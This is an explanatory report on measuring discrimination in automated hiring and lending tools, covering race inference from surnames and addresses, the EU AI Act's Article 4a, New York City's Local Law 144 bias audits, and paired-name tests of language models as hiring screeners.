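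Removing a proxy sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. Sharma trained a model to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for one racial category, because that category made up 12% of the population but about 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such losses could add up if many features were removed.

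Sharma proposes adjusting the feature instead of deleting it. A second model learns a correction for each person that makes the feature less revealing of their group. One version reduced the group's share in the most revealing range from 29% to 16%, and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added. The group could still be inferred from several features together, since the method adjusts them one at a time.

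The correction needs data on race during training, but not when the model is in use. Other remedies do too. Prince and Schwarcz suggest models that control for the characteristic to isolate the predictive power of permitted features. In the example of the biased managers, the employer would include the group when training the model, which would attribute the whole 20-point difference in ratings to the group and none of it to the district. When scoring applicants, the employer would enter the same average value for everyone's group, and each applicant would receive a predicted rating of 50%. A model trained without the group would give residents of the district 56% and everyone else 44%.

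This stops the district from acting as a substitute for the group but leaves the effect of the certificate, which the employer may still have to justify. It also works best for simple models, in which the effect of the group is a separate number. In a complex model, the group may change how much every other feature counts, so entering an average value for the group does not cleanly remove its effect.

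The EU's AI Act sets strict conditions for using the data needed for the correction. Some US lenders withhold data on race from their developers, who therefore cannot make the correction. An employer that never asked applicants about race cannot make it either, unless it finds another way to estimate their race.

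## How can discrimination be measured when nobody recorded the characteristic?

An auditor has to know each applicant's race to compare selection rates by race, but many organisations have never recorded it, sometimes because the law forbids it. Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) that US lenders must collect race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants but generally may not do so for other loans. The restriction makes it harder for a car lender to discriminate directly, but it also makes it difficult for anyone to check whether the lender's model disadvantages a group.

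In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits, with narrow exceptions. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so employers can record them under the ordinary data protection rules.

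People may also prefer not to answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that US health plans lack race data for most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination.

### Obtaining the real data

The simplest method is to ask people. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that even where US lenders cannot require applicants to state their race, they may invite them to do so, provided they use the answer only to check compliance.

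However, the people who answer may differ from those who do not. In an earlier example, an employer selected 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.76. Suppose the employer asks about group membership only after announcing its decisions, and everyone it selected replies but only half of those it rejected do. Among the people who replied, the selection rates are 67% and 55%, a ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. Asking before the decision avoids this error, but applicants who expect discrimination may still decline to answer. Missing answers are also a problem in New York City's compulsory audits.

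An organisation can sometimes link its records to official data that include the characteristic. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), does not ask for taxpayers' race, but North Carolina's public voter register includes it for many voters. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million records from the two sources by name and address. They did this in a separate secure system, and the other researchers received only anonymised results. Voters in one state may not resemble taxpayers elsewhere, so for some checks the researchers gave more weight to kinds of people the sample under-represented.

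A trusted third party can collect the characteristic so that the organisation under audit never sees it. Applicants tell the third party their ethnicity, the employer sends it each applicant's reference number and result, and the third party returns only the selection rates for each ethnic group. Xin and colleagues suggest that this is often more reliable than guessing people's race. But applicants still have to trust the third party enough to answer.

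With encrypted computation, nobody has to see the individual answers. One simple version is secret sharing, in which each applicant splits an answer into two random-looking numbers and sends them to different organisations. Suppose members of group B count as 1 and everyone else as 0, and the arithmetic wraps round at 100, so that 101 counts as 1. One member of group B splits 1 into 37 and 64, and another splits it into 5 and 96. A non-member splits 0 into 82 and 18. One organisation receives 37, 5 and 82, which add up to 124, and the other receives 64, 96 and 18, which add up to 178. Neither can work out anyone's group from its own numbers, but the two totals add up to 302, which counts as 2, the number of people in group B. Repeating the sum for selected applicants alone gives the number of group B members selected, which is also needed to calculate the group's selection rate.

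The protection fails if the two organisations pool their numbers, or if they publish a total for a group so small that it reveals one person's answer. In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that secure protocols for this kind of audit were lacking.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

When race was not recorded, US regulators and companies have often estimated it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and on where people live. The CFPB used it in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013. Meta has announced a BISG-based system for reducing racial bias in ad delivery, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

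The method starts from Bayes' rule. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(s, g | r) × P(r) / Σ [P(s, g | r′) × P(r′)]

The sum in the denominator covers every racial group r′. The census tables do not show how common each surname is among people of each race in each area. BISG therefore assumes that within a racial group, surname and area are independent, so that P(s, g | r) = P(s | r) × P(g | r). Bayes' rule also gives P(s | r) × P(r) = P(r | s) × P(s). Since P(s) appears in every term, it cancels:

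P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Suppose that a surname is equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person, and that 0.2% of all Black residents of the country but 0.05% of all White residents live in the area. Ignoring other groups, the probability that the person is Black is:

(0.5 × 0.002) / (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.0005) = 0.8

The area need not be mostly Black. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, 80,000 Black and 100,000 White people live in the area, so 44% of them are Black. The surname raises the probability that a resident is Black from 44% to 80%. Nationally, the surname is equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person, and because there are five times as many White people, it must be five times as common among Black people.

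An extended version, BIFSG, adds first names. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, the odds that they are Black rather than White double from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89.

The independence assumption often fails. Relatives with the same surname may live near each other, and the census groups people of Indian, Chinese and Korean origin into one Asian category, even though they have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The data also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

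Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It classified 81% of them correctly. However, it labelled almost a third of the Black voters as White, and about a fifth of the people it labelled as Black were White.

### How wrong guesses distort a disparity

Auditors commonly use these probabilities to estimate a disparity in one of two ways. They either label everyone with their most likely race or use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being White counts as 0.8 in the Black group and 0.2 in the White group.

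Chen and colleagues give an example with two areas of 100 people each. The richer area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer area has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer area and no one in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. But an auditor who infers group from address labels everyone in the richer area A and everyone in the poorer area B, and finds approval rates of 100% for A and 0% for B.

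The auditor's labels can also understate a disparity. Suppose another lender approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. It then approves 70 people in the richer area and 30 in the poorer one, so the auditor calculates approval rates of 70% for group A and 30% for group B.

| Lender's rule | True gap (percentage points) | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only the richer area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
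| Approves only group A | 100 | 40 | 16 |

Weighting is accurate if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same name and address. The lender that rejects all of group B violates that condition, so weighting hides most of its discrimination. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that weighting tended to understate the gap. Labels generally overstated it, by an amount that depended heavily on how certain a guess had to be before they used it as a label.

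Estimates of disparities based on inferred race can have large errors. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compared the shares of White and Black voters in North Carolina who had registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but a standard BISG estimate was 24.1. The paper's new method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that surnames have no connection with the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That assumption would fail for a hiring tool whose results depend on the names on CVs.

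Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG labels overstated one premium gap and understated another in the same dataset. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' based on self-reported race, and $3.42 higher based on BIFSG labels. For Hispanic voters, the gap was $3.55 based on self-reports and $3.32 based on the labels.

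Random mislabelling would have reduced the measured gap for Black voters to $1.71 by adding White people with lower premiums to the group labelled Black. But BIFSG's errors were related to premiums, because it tends to assign people to the most common group in their area, and premiums also vary by area. This more than offset the reduction. Even after adjustment for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the labels gave a gap of $2.27 instead of $1.74.

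### Reporting a range

An auditor who knows only the approval rate and the racial composition of each area cannot work out the exact gap, however many records there are. Kallus and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every value that is consistent with the data. In each area, the share of people who both belong to group A and have approval lies between two limits:

max(0, P(approved) + P(A) − 1) ≤ P(approved and A) ≤ min(P(approved), P(A))

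For the lender that approves 70 people in the richer area and 30 in the poorer one, this gives between 40 and 70 approved members of group A in the richer area and between 0 and 30 in the poorer area. Group A's approval rate could be from 40% to 100%. Because the lender approves 100 people in all, group B's rate falls from 60% to 0% as group A's rises. The gap could be anywhere from 20 points in favour of group B to 100 points in favour of group A. For the lender that approves only the richer area, the upper and lower limits are the same, so the gap must be 40 points.

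Additional assumptions can narrow the range. Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million US tax returns and found that the limits without assumptions could not even establish whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. They therefore compared two estimates. One used weights, and the other fitted a straight line to audit rates as the predicted probability of being Black rose from 0 to 1. If Y is whether the IRS audits someone, B is whether the person is Black and b is the predicted probability, then in a large sample:

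weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same predicted probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher predicted probability are audited more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Both appeared to be positive in the matched North Carolina records.

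Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the IRS did not know anyone's race. The range is wide, but every value in it indicates a large disparity. If a range includes equal audit rates, the study has neither found a disparity nor ruled one out. The researchers traced much of the gap to a policy of looking for overclaimed tax credits instead of all unpaid tax.

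### Characteristics that are harder to infer

BISG depends on residential segregation and on surnames that are more common in some racial groups than in others. It would work badly for disability, because disabled people mostly share surnames and neighbourhoods with people who are not disabled. Records of medical purchases might reveal more, but collecting them to guess someone's health would be more intrusive than asking. Disability also covers very different conditions, so an average across all disabled applicants could hide a tool's effect on deaf applicants, for example.

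Some names are good clues to religion, but they often reflect a family's ethnic background more than a person's beliefs. The 2009 study of Facebook found that online friendships can reveal sexual orientation, but a guess could expose someone to harm whether or not it is right. For both characteristics, asking people to answer voluntarily is more acceptable than guessing. An auditor can also run paired tests using invented profiles that state the characteristic, which requires no data about real people.

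In tests of tools that analyse images, a different characteristic may be more useful than the legally protected one. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes researchers who label skin type because they think fairness tests should use variables closer to the causes of a disparity.

### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

Article 4a of the AI Act gives organisations in the EU a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the article, replacing Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers can use Article 4a now to prepare for their duty to examine data for bias, which starts in December 2027.

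The new article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool can therefore rely on it. These additional organisations may look only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

For everyone, the processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Six conditions also apply:

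- **(a) No alternative:** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- **(b) Technical protection:** The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c) Controlled access:** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
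- **(d) No sharing:** No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- **(e) Deletion:** The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- **(f) Written reasons:** Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) probably means a provider should consider paired tests on invented CVs first. But these tests cannot show how a penalty for career gaps affects real groups of applicants, so the provider could argue that it also needs real data. Condition (d) makes outside audits harder, and the article does not specify whether an auditor working on the provider's behalf counts as another party. An organisation that deletes its data under condition (e) may need to collect new data when it updates the tool.

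In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported a wider legal basis in principle, but objected that the Commission's draft had weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The final text restores the "strictly necessary" test for both groups.

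The authorities also wanted to limit the use of sensitive data for other systems to cases where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. The final text lists the relevant kinds of bias but sets no separate threshold for how serious the harm must be. In response to a request for examples, recital 9 mentions tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, where bias could prevent some groups from accessing public services.

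The authorities found it unclear whether the draft required these additional organisations to test for bias or only allowed them to. The final text states that they are not obliged to test. The authorities also stressed that data protection regulators should be the main supervisors of this processing. Article 4a does not name a supervisor, but Article 2(7), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, keeps EU data protection law in force for personal data processed under the Act.

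## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits find?

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of the results, so outsiders can examine audits that would otherwise stay private. Researchers found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in about half of the audits. But missing and pooled data make most of these audits poor evidence for or against any particular employer.

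### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people who have applied for a specific job or are candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, it applies to screening at any stage, but not to searching a database of CVs for people to approach. The job must be at a New York office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

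To be covered by the law, the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is not covered, so two employers can use the same tool and only one of them may need an audit. Applicants cannot see how much weight recruiters give to a score.

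An employer covered by the law needs a new audit every year. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company, but the auditor does not need the city's approval. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

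The employer then publishes the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also publish the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, for example from names. They may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability.

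Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied. An employer that uses a tool without an audit risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, even if the tool is unbiased.

### Why the median can mislead

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that divides all applicants into two halves. An earlier draft of the rules used the groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither measure captures differences across the whole range of scores, so neither can reliably detect bias. They worked for Holistic AI, which conducts these audits.

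The median matters only if the employer's own cut-off is close to it. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

| Who advances | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 9,174 | 8,826 | 0.96 |
| Top 50% (above the median) | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top 20% | 2,279 | 1,721 | 0.76 |
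| Top 5% | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |

The audit would report 0.85 for every employer in the table. That figure overstates the disparity at an employer that rejects only the weakest tenth, and understates it at one that interviews only the top 5%.

An audit can also miss a gap that exists only among the highest scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest-scoring applicants, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors report disparities at all points in the range of scores.

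### What the published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position as a separate audit. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors, including about 2% of the Fortune 500.

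Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other companies may have ignored the yearly requirement, stopped using the tool or posted the new report somewhere hard to find.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Chance alone will often push a ratio below that level, because one audit can cover two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and fourteen combinations of these, some with very few people. When the researchers treated the results by sex, by race and by combination as separate sets, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of these were comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the low results, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths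 that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. If every group's rate is divided by the highest one, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes led it to divide by a different group's rate. For two of the tools, including a plagiarism detector, being "selected" was not the outcome an applicant would want, so the researchers left both out of their analysis of the ratios.

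### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, this information was incomplete for more than half of the applicants. The required ratios exclude all applicants with missing information.

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also assesses 50 people of unknown sex and selects 10 of them. If all 50 are women, the tool has selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

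| Who the 50 people are | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| 25 men and 25 women, 5 of each selected | 44% | 40% | 0.91 |
| All women | 50% | 37% | 0.73 |
| All men | 40% | 45% | 1.13 |

An auditor can calculate what mix of men and women among the 50 people of unknown sex would change the conclusion. If the tool selected men and women in this group at the same rate, about 41 of the 50 would have to be women for the ratio to fall below 0.8. That is unlikely unless women were much more reluctant than men to state their sex.

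The calculation needs the number of selected people among the 50, which the law does not require employers to publish. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated limits that allow for any number. If the tool assessed n people known to belong to a group and selected k of them, and the group of x others is unknown, the group's selection rate lies between:

k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

For the women in the example, the limits are 45/150 and 95/150, or 30% and 63%. Dividing these by the men's rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. Publishing one more number, the 10 people selected, would raise the ratio's lower limit to 0.73.

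Where audits disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those people belonged to the group in question. The researchers acknowledge that this is unlikely, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. These percentages show that many reassuring ratios depend on who declined to answer, but they are not estimates of how many tools have an adverse impact.

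### Pooled employers and invented data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. These data may come from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives small employers a large enough sample, but an employer that contributed 200 applications to a pool of 100,000 would hardly change the published ratio, even if its own ratio were very low.

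Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue that seemed to include some of the same analyses, and none of the companies made this clear.

Pooling can also hide disparities in individual positions, as Bommasani and colleagues found for pymetrics. Dunham reports that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool had adverse impact against their group (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). About 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced if the tool had selected them at the same rate as the most favoured group.

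Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. The city sets no standards for such data. At least one audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores instead of running the real tool on realistic applications, so its results cannot show how the tool treats anyone. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The researchers could not identify the type of data used in the remaining 9% of reports.

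### Why so few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, the first large study of compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, only months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the use of a tool from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

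The researchers could not call the other employers non-compliant, because an employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the law, or might have hidden a report too well for the students to find. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where a missing report does not show whether the employer has broken the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

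Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be rational, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, whereas a low ratio on a company's website could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination claim.

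If companies tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues could not prove that companies had done this, but they found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,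 NYC Promises Improvements*.

The city had also checked the published audits of 32 companies. DLA Piper reports that the city found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same material. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, also give the figure of 17 and say the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation.

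In its response, the city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap, because applicants who don't know that a tool assessed them are unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

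Zohran Mamdani became mayor a few weeks later, in January 2026, and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes their first initiatives, which concerned hidden fees and subscriptions. By autumn AI had become a priority too. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

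The department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. These changes give the department more capacity to look for missing audits, but employers are still free to decide that the audit law does not cover their tools.

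### Are flawed audits better than none?

Critics argue that the audits reassure people without informing them. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. One auditor said tools had "passed" its tests even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

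The law has done little for the job seekers it is meant to help. The students in Wright and colleagues' study had an hour of training and still struggled to find the reports or tell them apart from other legal notices. Even with a clear impact ratio, applicants could not tell whether they would fare better with a human recruiter, because employers do not have to publish ratios for human decisions.

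But the published summaries made most of this criticism possible. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the law requires employers to report the number of people in the unknown category. They noticed the identical results because employers had to post their figures. The 32 companies that the city and the Comptroller examined came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs because of the law, though applicants benefit from this only if its recruiters are less biased than the tools.

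The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for researchers and regulators than for applicants. Some of the flaws would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format that computers can read, and separate selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

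The legal risk of publishing a bad result is harder to remove. Wright and colleagues note that employers have no safe harbour to protect them from liability for results they disclose. A safe harbour would probably lead more employers to publish, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of evidence they need to bring a claim.

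## Do language models treat applicants differently because of their names?

In most recent tests, a name that suggests an applicant's race has little average effect on a language model's hiring decisions. Where there is an effect, it more often favours Black applicants than White ones, the reverse of what experiments have found among human employers. But studies that use other signals, tasks or models still find larger gaps, and a test may show no gap because it was too small or too obviously a test.

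### From employers to language models

Auditors took the paired test from field experiments on employers. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, giving each a name more common among either White or Black Americans. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

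Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 after adjusting for the employer and the type of job. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. Another review it cites found that discrimination against disabled and older candidates was at least as severe, though most tests of language models cover only race and sex.

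A recruiter would probably notice the same CV under two names, so field experimenters tend to send similar CVs and compare averages over many employers. An auditor testing a language model can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and repeat this for thousands of applications.

### McNemar's test on 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each request contained the company, title, location and date of a real entry-level job posting, and an invented candidate's education and work history. For each of 6,006 postings, the researchers made four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, for a total of 24,024 pairs.

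GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, said yes to White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. In most pairs it gave both candidates the same answer, and these pairs reveal nothing about which name it favoured. In 953 pairs it advanced only the candidate with the White-coded name (b), and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name (c). If names made no difference, each of these 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

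χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the model had advanced about half of all candidates, an ordinary comparison of the two selection rates would give a z of about 4.7, whereas the paired result corresponds to a z of 13.6. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, so the researchers also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

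Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The results by sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that training models to match human preferences first reversed the bias and later reduced it. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black-coded names in 2024, and was no longer significant in 2026. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared models before and after such training and also found that it increased the advantage of Black candidates. However, the 2023 figure comes from one model, which cannot represent every model released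 that year. The reversal would not make the tools lawful, because Title VII protects applicants of every race.

Many decisions can also differ between paired candidates even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its gap of 3 points implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-coded name and 1,460 the White-coded one. Some differences may be random, because a model can answer the same request differently even at its most predictable setting. The study cannot separate these from real effects of particular names.

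### Rating against ranking

Earlier studies of names disagreed about the direction of bias, and the format of the question might explain why. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and chose their main test before collecting data.

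For each domain, the study combined 12 applications with 40 names, using five male and five female names each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. In the transparent version of the ranking task, the four applications were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, they differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. This kept any single request from looking like a test of bias, while the average ranks could still show whether race affected the rankings.

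The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons across domains, groups and formats remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the rates for Black and White applicants differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half the advantage Lukk reported. That difference would have been barely significant if it had been the only one tested.

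These are averages over five models, so they may not contradict Gao and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black-coded names by about one point in Gao's test. If the other four models had no gap, averaging could make Qwen's hard to see.

A candidate's place on the list mattered at least as much as race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

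In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found a stronger position effect in the opposite direction. All four models they tested chose the better of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the better CV less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could therefore find bias for or against that applicant, depending on the model.

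### What a null result can rule out

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the test was too small to detect one. Suppose an auditor submits 100 pairs, and a tool advances only the White-named copy in four of them and only the Black-named copy in two. The gap is 2 points, almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's, but McNemar's test statistic is only 0.17. The 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points in favour of Black applicants to 7 in favour of White ones, so the result does not show that the tool is unbiased.

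An equivalence test makes a null result more informative. The auditor decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If they do, the auditor can report an upper limit on the bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the disparities Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. For hiring ratings, the data excluded any advantage above 0.084 points, just inside the margin. For hiring rankings, the first interval ran from −0.15 to 0.20 places, far too wide to exclude the published penalty. They then added 12,000 more places in disguised rankings, which lowered the limit to 0.052 places, below the margin. They decided on this extension after seeing the first result and reported it separately. In lending and triage, the limits on ranking effects were 0.132 and 0.232 places,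 so the results there don't rule out a penalty of the published size.

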